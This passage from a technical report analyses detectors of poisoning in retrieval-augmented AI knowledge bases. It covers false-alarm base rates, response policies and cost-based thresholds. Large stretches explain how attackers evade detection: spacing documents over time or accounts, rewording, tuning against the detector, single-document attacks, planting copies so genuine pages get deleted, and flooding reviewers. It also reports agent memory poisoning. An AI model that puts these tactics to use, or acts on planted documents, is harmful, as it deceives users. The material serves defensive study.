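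precision = Md / (Md + Nf)

Here M is the number of poisoned documents, d is the share of them that the detector catches, N is the number of honest documents, and f is the false-positive rate. On Natural Questions, CleanBase flagged about 48,000 honest documents and roughly 450 poisoned ones. Its precision was therefore 0.93%, or about 107 honest documents for every poisoned one. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged document would need about 40 weeks of full-time work.

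The detector would probably do worse on a real knowledge base, because the test collection contained 100 campaigns at once. With a single campaign of five documents, about one flagged document in 10,700 would be poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 590,000 while the detector still caught as many poisoned documents.

Reviewing whole groups saves time but hardly changes the ratio of false alarms to real attacks. If the wrongly flagged documents came in groups of four, the reviewer would have to check about 12,000 honest groups to find at most 100 campaigns.

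Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer logs for intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small office that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Catching only 70% of intrusions has a much smaller effect, lowering the two-thirds to 58%. Axelsson also cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

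Recent AI security tools have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluated detectors of prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack a model. One detector's precision fell from 89% when one text in ten was an attack to 7% when one in a thousand was an attack. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that precision depends as much on the mix of honest cases as on how rare attacks are, because detectors flag honest cases that resemble attacks more often than ordinary activity. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on product launches and corrections as well as on random pages.

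Many published results can't be used for this calculation. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 evaluations of defenses against RAG poisoning and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defense would use.

### Are the lost documents redundant?

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase can flag many honest documents, but argue that removing them does little harm because they mostly repeat what other documents say. They tested this with up to 500 ordinary questions per collection. Removing the flagged documents lowered the average share of questions for which the search found a relevant document from 66.0% to 65.7%.

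That test was very unlikely to show a large loss, because CleanBase removed at most about 4% of the honest documents in any collection. Most randomly chosen questions would not have needed a removed document, even if no other document could have replaced the removed ones.

Jin and colleagues also ran a harder test. They sampled honest documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question from each one. They then measured recall, the share of questions for which the search returned the source document:

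| Collection | Recall with no defense | Recall after CleanBase |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| FiQA | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| ArguAna | 95.2% | 80.8% |
| SciFact | 100.0% | 78.3% |
| FEVER | 98.2% | 91.0% |
| Average | 93.8% | 85.0% |

Even these drops understate the loss per removed document, because the sample included documents that only the other two detectors flagged and CleanBase left in place. The SciFact percentages fit a sample of about 23 questions, of which 5 were lost. CleanBase wrongly flagged about 0.1% of SciFact's 5,183 documents, which is also about five, so it probably lost every question whose source it removed, since a search can't return a deleted document.

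Recall therefore can't show whether another document could have supplied the answer. The match between the model's answers and reference answers is a better guide, and that score fell only from 83.4% to 82.8%. This somewhat supports the redundancy argument, but the score falls little even when most sources are missing. PromptGuard removed so many source documents that recall fell to 10.3%, yet the answers still scored 73.8%. Since losing nearly all the sources lowered the score by only about 10 points, a drop of 0.6 points is larger than it looks. CleanBase's loss in recall was about 11% of PromptGuard's, and its loss in answer quality was about 6% of PromptGuard's. Other documents may have made up for some of the missing ones, although a difference this small could also be chance.

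Redundancy also helps less when a detector removes whole groups. If three pages explain the same procedure, each is a backup for the other two, but CleanBase flags all three together. The answer remains available only if a page outside the group also gives it.

Of the answers that CoordGuard made worse, 80% lost their only supporting evidence. Li and colleagues found that near-copies accounted for just 1% of the worsened answers, so merging duplicates beforehand would help almost none of them.

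### Who bears the cost

These studies report false alarms by collection, not by type of writer, so we have to infer from how the signals work whose documents are most likely to be wrongly flagged.

New contributors are probably at the greatest risk from false alarms because they have no links or posting history to offset a suspicious burst or cluster. They may also just leave if their page disappears, whereas a regular contributor can ask what happened.

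Breaking news sets off both timing and similarity checks, because many outlets publish nearly the same facts within an hour. Holding a story for even a day can remove most of its value. Specialist subjects can also cause false alarms, because their few writers tend to share terms and cite one another, and sometimes work in the same office. A false alarm there is more likely to remove the only source.

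Documents in minority languages may also be wrongly flagged. An embedding model trained mostly on English might place texts too close together if they are in a language that was rare in its training data. A similarity threshold computed from the whole collection would mostly reflect English documents, so it would not correct for this. The reviewer may also be unable to read the flagged page.

An operator can check whether some groups are wrongly flagged more often by measuring the false-positive rate separately by language, topic and account age. A safer remedy than setting a separate threshold for each category is to give the affected groups faster review by someone who knows the language or subject. Separate thresholds are riskier because small categories may not have enough honest examples for conformal calibration, and an attacker can choose the category with the loosest threshold. Kumar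 and Sahaym prevent attackers from choosing a threshold in their system by not letting any field in a document affect which one applies to it.

### What to do with a flagged group

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the basic dilemma in intrusion detection. Acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring all of them makes the detector useless. A knowledge base allows several responses between these two extremes.

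| Response | Cost if the documents are honest | Risk if they are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | Users lose the information, perhaps permanently | None from these documents |
| Hold them back | Users get the information late | None until release |
| Rank them lower | Users may miss the information | They may still reach the model on subjects with few documents |
| Limit how many related documents reach the model | The answer may lack detail | One planted document can be enough |
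| Send them to a reviewer but keep them visible | The reviewer's time | The attack continues until the review |

Automatic deletion is hard to justify when fewer than 1% of flagged documents are poisoned. Hiding flagged documents from search gives the same protection, and the operator can reverse it by changing one field in the database. Xu and colleagues advise keeping a record of hidden documents for as long as any backup contains them, so that restoring a backup doesn't make them visible again.

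Ranking suspicious passages lower or limiting their number is gentler than removing them, but lets more attacks through. Li and colleagues tested GRADA, a defense that reorders retrieved passages using the similarities among them. The attack still succeeded 25% to 35% of the time, depending on the settings, compared with 15% when CoordGuard removed the suspicious passages. They also tried keeping one passage from each suspicious cluster and filling the empty places from further down the search results. Attack success then rose to between 45% and 49%, compared with 58% with no defense. Both the passage they kept and the replacements could have been planted.

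Removing poisoned documents doesn't by itself produce the right answer. Among questions whose answers the attack had changed, CoordGuard's filtering led to the correct answer 21% of the time and the attacker's answer 12% of the time. In most other cases, the model gave a different wrong answer. When Li and colleagues replaced the removed passages with ones known to be clean, the share of correct answers rose to 40%. An operator could do something similar by keeping a smaller set of checked documents and drawing replacements only from that set.

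The operator also has to decide how much to hide. In one test by Xu and colleagues, hiding everything from the suspicious source, its whole batch, or only the affected items removed 100% of the poison in each case. Collateral removal of honest content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. Hiding single items works this well only if the operator knows which ones are bad. If a password was stolen, the operator is justified in hiding everything submitted with it since the theft. A tight cluster by itself is reason to hide only the cluster.

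### Showing documents before checking them

Holding every new document until someone has checked it is safe but slow. Bounded Provisional Visibility, which Xu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is a compromise. A new document becomes searchable at once and stays searchable if a checking program approves it within a time limit, T. Otherwise, a separate timer hides it until the program approves it. Each document gets only one such trial period.

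The time a document can spend in search results without approval is then at most

T + δ

where δ is the time the search software takes to stop returning a document after its deadline. The timer has to run separately from the checking program. When the two shared a queue and the checker fell far behind, documents stayed visible for 50 times the intended limit.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 600 newsgroup posts with a checker that was badly behind. They counted how often searches returned poisoned passages, and report these medians across five runs:

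| Policy | Poisoned results | When honest documents appeared |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49 | At once |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Show first, no deadline | 34 | At once |
| Show first, one-second deadline | 7 | At once, but with later gaps |

The main drawback is the gaps during which honest documents are unavailable. When the checker fell behind, all six new honest documents in each run reached their deadline and disappeared. Five came back before the run ended, typically after 5.3 seconds. Doubling the deadline to two seconds would shorten the gaps, but it also doubled the number of poisoned results to 14. When the checker kept up, the deadline made no difference.

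The table assumes a checker that is always right. With a real detector, 65 of 320 honest items failed the check, and any poisoned passage that passed stayed visible for the rest of the run.

For coordinated campaigns, wrong approvals are the more serious limitation. A check for coordination will normally approve a campaign's first document, so the operator has to be able to withdraw that approval when later documents reveal the pattern.

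Human review also lengthens the delays. With a one-day deadline and a three-day review queue, a page submitted on Monday would disappear on Tuesday and return on Thursday. A router manufacturer could probably wait three days for a new support page, so it should check pages before adding them. A news assistant can't wait that long, so a short trial period makes more sense.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

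Let p be the probability that a flagged group is a real campaign, L the harm done by a missed campaign and B the harm done by hiding an honest group. Letting the group through has an expected cost of pL, and hiding it costs (1 − p)B. Hiding is therefore cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + L/B)

Kumar and Sahaym apply this rule to individual documents. If missing a poisoned document does 20 times as much harm as hiding a clean one, the system should hide any document with more than a 4.8% chance of being poisoned.

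Review is a third option. If it costs c and the reviewer is always right, it is cheaper than letting the group through when p > c/L, and cheaper than hiding it when p < 1 − c/B. Suppose the router manufacturer estimates that a missed campaign costs $20,000 in support calls and returns, and that hiding an honest group costs $200. A 15-minute review at $60 an hour costs $15. The company should review any group whose probability is between 0.075% and 92.5%, hide groups above that range without waiting for a review, and let through those below it.

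These rules need accurate probabilities, which detectors often don't provide. In one test, Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical texts with shuffled words until they were as long as ordinary ones. Their detector still ranked most poisoned texts as more suspicious than honest ones, but at its chosen threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned texts. With a threshold set to flag 5% of honest documents, it would have missed 32.1%.

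It is often safer to test several thresholds on real honest groups and simulated campaigns, then compare the total cost of each. For N honest groups and M campaigns a year, the yearly cost is

Nfc + M(1 − d)L

where f is now the share of honest groups flagged and d is the share of campaigns caught. Suppose the manufacturer receives 100,000 groups of documents a year, expects two campaigns, and measures the rates in the first two columns:

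| Honest groups flagged | Campaigns caught | Review hours a year | Review cost | Cost of missed campaigns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no detector) | None | 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 25 | $1,500 | $28,000 | $29,500 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 125 | $7,500 | $20,000 | $27,500 |
| 2% | 70% | 500 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| 5% | 80% | 1,250 | $75,000 | $8,000 | $83,000 |

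The cheapest setting flags 0.5% of honest groups and misses half the campaigns. Its precision is only 0.2%, because the reviewer sees about 500 false alarms for each real one. Low precision can be acceptable when each false alarm costs $15 and the documents stay visible during review. If the company automatically hid every flagged group, at a cost of $200 for each one wrongly hidden, those 500 false alarms would cost $100,000.

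The best setting depends on the estimated harm. If a missed campaign cost $200,000, the 2% setting would be cheapest, but a company with only 200 reviewer hours a year could not use it. Ten times as many campaigns would have the same effect, because M and L enter the formula only as a product. If there were only one campaign every five years, having no detector would cost $4,000 a year, less than the $4,300 for the cheapest setting.

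Operators rarely know how often they are attacked. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible attack rates and checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. The manufacturer could limit review to pages about passwords, payments and support phone numbers.

Removing alarms that the release calendar explains may help more than moving the threshold. If the calendar accounts for nine in ten false alarms at the 2% setting, review takes 50 hours instead of 500 and the total cost falls to $15,000, lower than in any row of the table. That figure assumes that attackers don't time their campaigns to match releases.

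The best threshold also depends on how well reviewers recognize poisoned documents. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with experience in language research judged 600 documents. They flagged 56.7% of those made with PoisonedRAG but only 14.7% of those from an attack designed to read naturally. They judged documents individually, so a reviewer who can compare a whole group and see its metadata might do better. But if the manufacturer's reviewer recognized only half of the flagged campaigns, the 0.5% setting would cost $37,500, barely less than having no detector, and the 0.1% setting would become the cheapest at $35,500. The company can estimate how many campaigns its reviewers recognize by occasionally putting simulated ones in the review queue, which would also let reviewers see campaigns more than once a year.

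### Provoking false alarms on purpose

An attacker might also try to get honest documents removed, which Kumar and Sahaym list among attackers' possible goals, along with damaging trust in honest sources. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could raise the upper limit on CleanBase's false-positive rate by changing how many documents they plant and how similar those documents are.

CleanBase's rule suggests an easy way for an attacker to get a genuine document deleted, although how well it would work in practice is a matter of inference. The attacker could take a manufacturer's page on resetting a password, rewrite it accurately in two slightly different ways, and submit both versions. If the three pages are similar enough, CleanBase links them into a group and flags them all. An operator who deletes flagged groups automatically would delete the official page. The attacker could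 then add one false page, which would have no accurate page to compete with and would not be flagged because it belongs to no group. Fact-checking the two copies would not help, because they are accurate.

The other signals probably have similar weaknesses. An attacker could submit wiki pages on the same narrow topics as an honest contributor, within an hour of that person's submissions, until the two accounts appeared to act together. An attacker could also make an honest site look like part of a link farm by linking to it from many spam pages. Operators can prevent that by not counting incoming links against a page, since its owner doesn't control them.

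As a partial defense against planted copies, the operator can hold back only the recent arrivals when a flagged group also contains long-trusted pages. The official password page would then stay. This rule doesn't protect new honest pages, and it would leave in place a planted page that had gone unnoticed long enough to become trusted.

Attackers could also overload the reviewer with harmless pages that trigger the alarm. Axelsson repeats old security advice that the best time to get past an alarm system is during normal operation, when staff are used to false alarms. At 125 hours a year, the manufacturer's reviewer can examine about ten groups a week, so thirty harmless pages submitted as ten groups of three would use up that time. If unreviewed pages go live automatically after a week, the attacker can then submit the poisoned pages and have them published without review. Keeping pages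 hidden until they are reviewed would prevent this, but the backlog would also hold up pages from honest contributors.

A separate review allowance for each ingestion route would work better than a limit on pending pages per account, which would do little because the attacker can open more accounts. With separate allowances, a flood of pages through the public form would delay other pages from that form but not corrections from the company's own staff.

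## Testing the detector against patient and distributed attackers

Most published detection rates come from tests in which the attacker knew nothing about the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and changes the campaign to avoid it, so those rates can be a poor guide to how well the detector works against such an attacker.

Thornton found that hybrid search, a defense that is not a detector, was much weaker once the attacker adapted to it. Hybrid search adds exact keyword matching to embedding search. When Thornton planted pairs of documents written only for embedding search, switching to hybrid search cut the share of 50 attempts in which the search returned both documents from 38% to zero. Thornton then wrote pairs for both kinds of scoring, and hybrid search returned both documents in all 25 attempts, although only 20% to 44% of those pairs also stayed out of the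 results for harmless questions. The second test used a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941, so the planted documents had less competition, but it still shows that hybrid search does not stop every attack.

An operator can run similar tests by adding simulated campaigns to a record of real arrivals. The tests should include attackers who spread documents over time or across accounts, vary the wording, or use only one or two documents. For each campaign, the operator should record whether the detector flags it and whether the system still gives the attacker's answer. Both results matter because a campaign can escape detection by becoming too weak to work, and a single document missed from a mostly detected campaign can still change an answer.

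### Spreading documents over time

In the earlier example of a topic that gains 0.2 documents a day, three planted documents in one day are conspicuous, because three or more arrive by chance on only about one day in 870. If the attacker spreads those three over 30 days, they add to the six honest documents expected in that time, for an expected total of nine. Without an attack, nine or more arrive in about 15% of months. An operator with 10,000 such topics would therefore see about 1,500 of them reach nine by chance in an average month.

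To keep false alarms below one a month across all those topics, the operator would have to set the monthly limit at 18 documents. Three planted documents would then raise an alarm only if at least 15 honest ones arrived in the same month, and the chance of that is about 1 in 700. These figures assume independent arrivals. If honest documents arrive in clumps, so that the variance of monthly counts is three times their mean, nine or more arrive in about 23% of months.

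Waiting hides an attack much less well in a quiet topic. If a topic gains two documents a year, the chance of three or more arriving in a given 30 days is about 1 in 1,500. An attacker would have to spread three documents over most of a year before the total looked ordinary. Added to the usual two, they would make five, and five or more arrive by chance in about 5% of years. Planted documents also face the least competition in quiet topics, so the timing test is strongest in the topics many attackers would prefer to target.

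### Cumulative-sum tests

A monthly count starts again from zero each month, so a small excess that continues for a year never builds up. Cumulative-sum tests, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, carry the excess forward. The score on day t is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is the number of documents that arrived that day and k is a daily allowance. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a limit, h. If λ₀ is the normal arrival rate and λ₁ is the higher rate the operator wants to detect, the best allowance for Poisson arrivals is

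k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

Suppose an attacker adds three documents a month to the example topic indefinitely, which raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a day. Each arrival adds 1 to the score, and each day subtracts the allowance, which is 0.247 in this case. Without the attack, arrivals add an average of only 0.2 a day, so the score keeps falling back to zero. During the attack, it climbs by an average of about 0.05 a day.

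With h set at about 22, this test raises false alarms about as often as the monthly limit of 18. By a standard approximation, it would take about a year on average to detect the attack, compared with about 15 years for the monthly limit. Even so, the attacker would have planted nearly 40 documents before the test detected the attack.

Longer memory helps because a steady excess grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time. After a month, the attacker has added 3 documents to a count whose standard deviation is 2.4, and after a year, about 36 to a count whose standard deviation is 8.5.

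This advantage disappears if the campaign stops. Five documents spread over a year are well within the normal variation of 8.5, and they can add at most 5 to a score that must reach 22. A cumulative-sum test is therefore useful against an attacker who keeps publishing, but not against a patient one who needs only the five documents used in PoisonedRAG.

Counting only the more suspicious arrivals lets the test detect an attack sooner. Suppose one in ten honest documents on the topic comes from an account less than a month old, and the attacker uses only new accounts. The normal rate of such arrivals is 0.02 a day, and the attack raises it to 0.12. At the same false-alarm rate, a cumulative-sum test on these arrivals would detect the attack in about 80 days, after eight planted documents. An attacker could avoid this test by using older accounts, which take time to prepare or money to buy.

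As with seasonal baselines, an operator who keeps recalculating the normal rate from all arrivals will eventually make steady poisoning look normal.

### What waiting costs the attacker

An attacker who plants one document now and two more over the following months loses little by waiting, because the first document can produce most of the campaign's effect. In a controlled test by Li and colleagues, one planted passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer 48% of the time, compared with 58% for three.

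Someone might correct or delete the early documents before the attacker plants the last one. If each had a 5% chance of removal every month, an attacker who planted five at monthly intervals would still have an average of 4.5 when the last one arrived. The loss would be much greater on a wiki whose volunteers revert most false edits within hours.

Waiting hurts an attacker most when the false claim has a deadline. False quarterly results are useful to a fraudster for only a few days, and a false claim about a candidate has to spread before the election. Customers paying for poisoning as a service may also expect results by a certain date. A scammer promoting a false support number has no such deadline and can add pages for years.

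Spreading documents over time also doesn't change their embeddings, so CleanBase can still flag them once the third document arrives. An attacker who just waits avoids only the burst test. Operators should therefore test evasions in combination as well as separately.

### Delay without a slow campaign

No published study appears to have spread a poisoning campaign over weeks and measured how well it could be detected from arrival times. Several studies describe sleeping or staged attacks, but the delay is usually between when a document is planted and when it takes effect.

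Thornton's "sleeper" and "trigger" documents, for example, have different roles but don't arrive at different times in the tests. The trigger carries the harmful instructions, and none of the five models produced harmful output when Thornton gave them the sleeper without it. An operator who found and removed only the trigger would therefore have stopped the attack. If a real attacker planted the sleeper months before the trigger, it would do no damage in the meantime, unlike the first document of a PoisonedRAG campaign.

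Attacks on the memory of AI agents can take effect after a delay. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested documents that lead an assistant to save a false note about its user, then checked whether the note changed the assistant's behavior in a new conversation without the document. GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant on one part of the test, saving only 15 of 200 notes meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack both saved the note and changed later conversations in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behavior.

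Each of these attacks can work through a single note, so a burst test has no group of notes to detect, no matter how long the note stays dormant. The split attack that Gao and colleagues describe writes several notes in separate conversations, so it would be a better starting point for a timing test. A researcher could vary the gap between the conversations from minutes to months and measure how detection changes.

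The record of where a note came from can survive a long delay. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, traces one malicious email instruction from an agent's first session to just before its twentieth. The agent was still receiving the instruction at that point, but the memory entry still had a link to the session in which it was written. In another example, the agent's memory search returned 12 harmless facts, and the software then added seven linked records, one of which contained the poison. A detector that checked only the 12 search results would have missed it, so tests should cover everything the model receives.

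### Spreading documents over accounts and sources

Deshmukh and Das's MemShield test appears to be the only direct measurement of how well rotating writers evades detection. Detection fell much further when the attacker also avoided the other two signals. That result is more useful because an attacker who can open several accounts can usually space out their submissions too.

For a knowledge base, the result probably depends on the kind of accounts the attacker has. Accounts opened months apart share fewer traces than accounts opened together, and stolen accounts with long honest histories may share none. An operator should test these cases separately, because an average across them would depend mostly on how many of each kind the tester included.

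An attacker can also spread documents over several databases that feed the same assistant. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* measured this with five documents per question. Each document weakly supported the same false answer within an otherwise ordinary paragraph. The researchers tested 108 combinations of data, search method, number of retrieved documents, databases and language model, then estimated the average effect of each choice.

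Adding a clean second database lowered the attack's success by about 8 percentage points, and then poisoning that database too brought it back up by 11. An attacker who poisoned both databases would therefore do only about 3 points better than one who poisoned a system with a single database. However, the second database was a copy of the first, and an independent source might protect the system better.

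Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack's success by about 8 points, because more of the weak documents reached the model together. The researchers also scored how openly each document pushed the false answer, and most of the text looked normal by that measure. They did not test timing, accounts, or how tightly the documents clustered. All five documents contain the main terms of the same question, so their embeddings may still be close together.

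### Rewording the documents

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against two attackers who tried to make their documents less alike. One knew the general method but not its settings, and had a language model rewrite the documents to be as different as possible while keeping their meaning. The other knew everything, including the detector's embedding model, and adjusted the documents to stay close to the question but far from one another. These are averages over six collections:

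| | Attacker lacks the detector's details | Attacker has them |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents missed, ordinary attack | 5.7% | 34.2% |
| Poisoned documents missed, adapted attack | 20.3% | 96.1% |
| Success of ordinary attack, no defense | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| Success of adapted attack, no defense | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Success of adapted attack, with CleanBase | 20.0% | 37.3% |

The researchers point out that evading detection makes the attack less effective. They report drops of 32.7 and 11.5 percentage points from the ordinary attack on an undefended system to the adapted attack on a defended one, and take this as evidence that CleanBase is robust.

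This conclusion is fair for the attacker who lacks the details, since rewording accounts for about 6 points of the drop and removing documents accounts for the other 27. For the fully informed attacker, about 10 points of the 11.5-point drop come from the attacker's own changes and only 1.4 from CleanBase removing documents. Against that attacker, the detector has almost no effect beyond discouraging attackers from making their documents alike.

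The comparison also leaves out whether an attacker facing CleanBase would do better by adapting. In the main tests, the basic attack succeeded against CleanBase 8% of the time without adapting, and the optimized attack succeeded 30% of the time. Adapting to evade detection raised those rates to 20% and 37%, although it made both attacks less effective on an undefended system.

The results behind these averages vary widely between collections. CleanBase missed 41% of the reworded documents on Natural Questions, where the attack still succeeded 52% of the time, but less than 1% on SciFact. The fully informed attacker's success rate without any defense also fell most on Natural Questions, from 90% to 60%. Pushing the documents apart made them match the question less well, and the planted share of the retrieved documents fell from 97% to 53%.

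The 96% miss rate comes from a test in which the search system and the detector used the same embedding model. An operator can run the detector on a different model and keep that model secret. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether documents tuned to look dissimilar under one model also look dissimilar under another, which would help operators judge how much secrecy helps. The second model would have to be a good one, since CleanBase missed most of the basic attack's documents on Natural Questions when it used ANCE.

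### Rewording against CoordGuard

CoordGuard is harder to evade by rewording, because it compares only the passages retrieved for one question and has no fixed similarity limit for the whole collection. Li and colleagues tried several kinds of adaptation against its always-filter mode, which removes the top cluster whenever there is one:

| What the attacker changed | Success with no defense | Success with CoordGuard |
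|---|---|---|
| Chose versions with lower cluster scores | 59.0% → 58.8% | 18.0% → 21.9% |
| Chose versions that also persuaded the model | 59% → 74% | 16.6% → 22.5% |
| Gave different reasons for the same false answer | 55.8% → 67.8% | 15.1% → 14.4% |

In the last row, which tests what the researchers call premise-splitting, a cluster formed in 94.5% of cases, slightly more often than before. The researchers had expected the cluster to break up, since the passages no longer supported one another's arguments, but every passage still named the subject of the question. Premise-splitting made the attack stronger against a system with no detector but did not help it against CoordGuard.

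Simple paraphrasing also backfired, making the attack easier to detect. The attacker did better with a generator told to coordinate the passages only loosely, succeeding 29% of the time against the filter and 55% without it. The 29% is the highest success rate among these tests of the always-filter mode, though it comes from a separate test with its own setup and isn't strictly comparable with the figures in the table.

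Because the always-filter mode loses so many correct answers, many operators would use the threshold mode instead. How well it resists attackers depends on the threshold. At the 80% setting, which leaves four in five honest questions alone, choosing versions with lower scores didn't help the attacker. At the 95% setting, the same tactic cut the share of attacks that triggered the filter from 33% to 13%, and the attack succeeded 50.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms therefore also makes evasion easier, and a test against ordinary attacks would understate this effect.

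Li and colleagues' attackers chose from texts that a language model had already written. None of them optimized the documents against the whole system, from search to final answer. The models that wrote the answers were also small. A well-resourced attacker might do better.

### Using one or two documents

CleanBase flags only groups of at least three documents, so it cannot flag a campaign of one or two. Jin and colleagues argue that smaller campaigns are also weaker. On FiQA, the collection of financial questions, cutting the basic attack from five documents to two lowered its success rate from 42% to 29% when Llama 2 wrote the answers.

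That is a real cost, but two undetected documents are worth more than five detected ones. The options on FiQA look like this:

| Campaign | Success with no defense | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary documents | 45% | 13% |
| Five reworded documents | 38% | 19% |
| Two ordinary documents | 29% | about 29% |
| Five documents tuned against the detector | 37% | 33% |

The first row comes from the main tests, so it differs slightly from the 42% above. An attacker without the detector's details would do best with two documents. CleanBase then lowers the attacker's best result from about 45% to 29%, whereas a test with ordinary attacks suggests a drop to 13%. Operators should test a detector against several evasions, report the attacker's best result, and judge the detector by it.

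Li and colleagues' controlled test suggests that the loss from using fewer documents can be smaller still:

| Planted passages the model received | Model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 2 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 57.8% |

The first passage adds 42 percentage points, the second adds 6 and the third adds 3.5. Planting more documents also makes the search more likely to return at least one of them, a benefit the table leaves out. The FiQA test includes it, which may partly explain the larger drop there.

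Lowering CleanBase's minimum group size from three to two would catch some pairs of planted documents. It would also flag every legitimate document with one very close neighbor, and it would still miss a document planted alone.

### Attacks designed for a single document

The attacks in those tests were designed to use several planted documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with one. The planted document describes the correct answer as outdated, so the attack doesn't depend on outnumbering the honest passages. The researchers tested it on 100 questions from each of three collections, with one document planted and five retrieved for each question.

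CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time, depending on the collection and the model. A single document from the basic PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 52% to 83% of the time under the same conditions. CorruptRAG worked about as well when the system retrieved 30 documents instead of five, which suggests that adding legitimate passages to the prompt doesn't necessarily weaken the effect of a planted one.

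None of the four defenses in that study stopped the attack. On Natural Questions, rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 91%, and retrieving extra correct documents lowered it to 80%. A language model asked to spot poisoned texts caught only 10% of them and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. None of the defenses used metadata, but most of the metadata signals that depend on coordination would have had nothing to detect.

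The four language models in those tests were all from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* that modern models often reject a document that openly contradicts their existing knowledge or the other passages. Their own single-document attack avoids open contradiction and was the most effective overall of those they compared on four open-weight models. *DenialRAG* compared five single-document attacks on eight models and found that none was consistently the strongest. Operators should therefore test single-document attacks on the model they use, and again after each upgrade.

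Zhao and colleagues' attacker also refines the document entirely offline, so an operator won't find suspicious trial submissions in the edit history. The attack leaves only the record of one submission, including the account, the source and the time. Hub detection doesn't need a group, but it would miss a document aimed at one narrow question.

### Which attackers can afford to evade

The cost of evasion depends mainly on how many answers the attacker wants to change and how soon. For comparison, consider an attacker with one target question and another with 50, each on a different topic:

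| Evasion | One target question | Fifty target questions |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cheap, unless the claim has a deadline | Weeks or months |
| Separate accounts | A few accounts | 50 accounts or more, or some reuse |
| Rewording with a language model | Cheap | Cheap |
| Tuning against the detector | Requires its embedding model, and weakens the attack | The same, repeated for every question |
| One or two documents per question | Some loss of success, perhaps little | Still 50 to 100 documents in total |

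An attacker who targets only one question has the easier task. A single document creates no burst, shared account or cluster. The measured loss from using only one document is about 10 percentage points in Li and colleagues' test and somewhat more on FiQA, but an attack designed to use one document may lose nothing. The price of false accounts also matters less, because this attacker needs only one.

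The attacker with 50 questions can't reduce the campaign below 50 documents. Suppose they all come through a public form that normally gains 20 pages a day. Over ten days, 50 extra pages are about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected 200, which a test of the form's total would probably detect. Over 50 days, they are only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected 1,000. The attacker can hide the volume by spreading the documents over about seven weeks, but still has to either open 50 accounts or reuse some, which risks linking the documents.

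Both attackers can use a language model to reword documents in seconds. Rewording helped against CleanBase but often failed against CoordGuard. Tuning documents against a particular detector is much more effective, though the operator can make this harder. An attacker can rehearse against a published method with its default settings and a public embedding model, but not against settings the operator has kept private.

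Deadlines and scale are the hardest constraints for an attacker to avoid. The detector should therefore work best against someone who needs many false answers quickly, such as a scammer impersonating hundreds of companies before a holiday, and worst against someone who wants to change one obscure answer and has no deadline.
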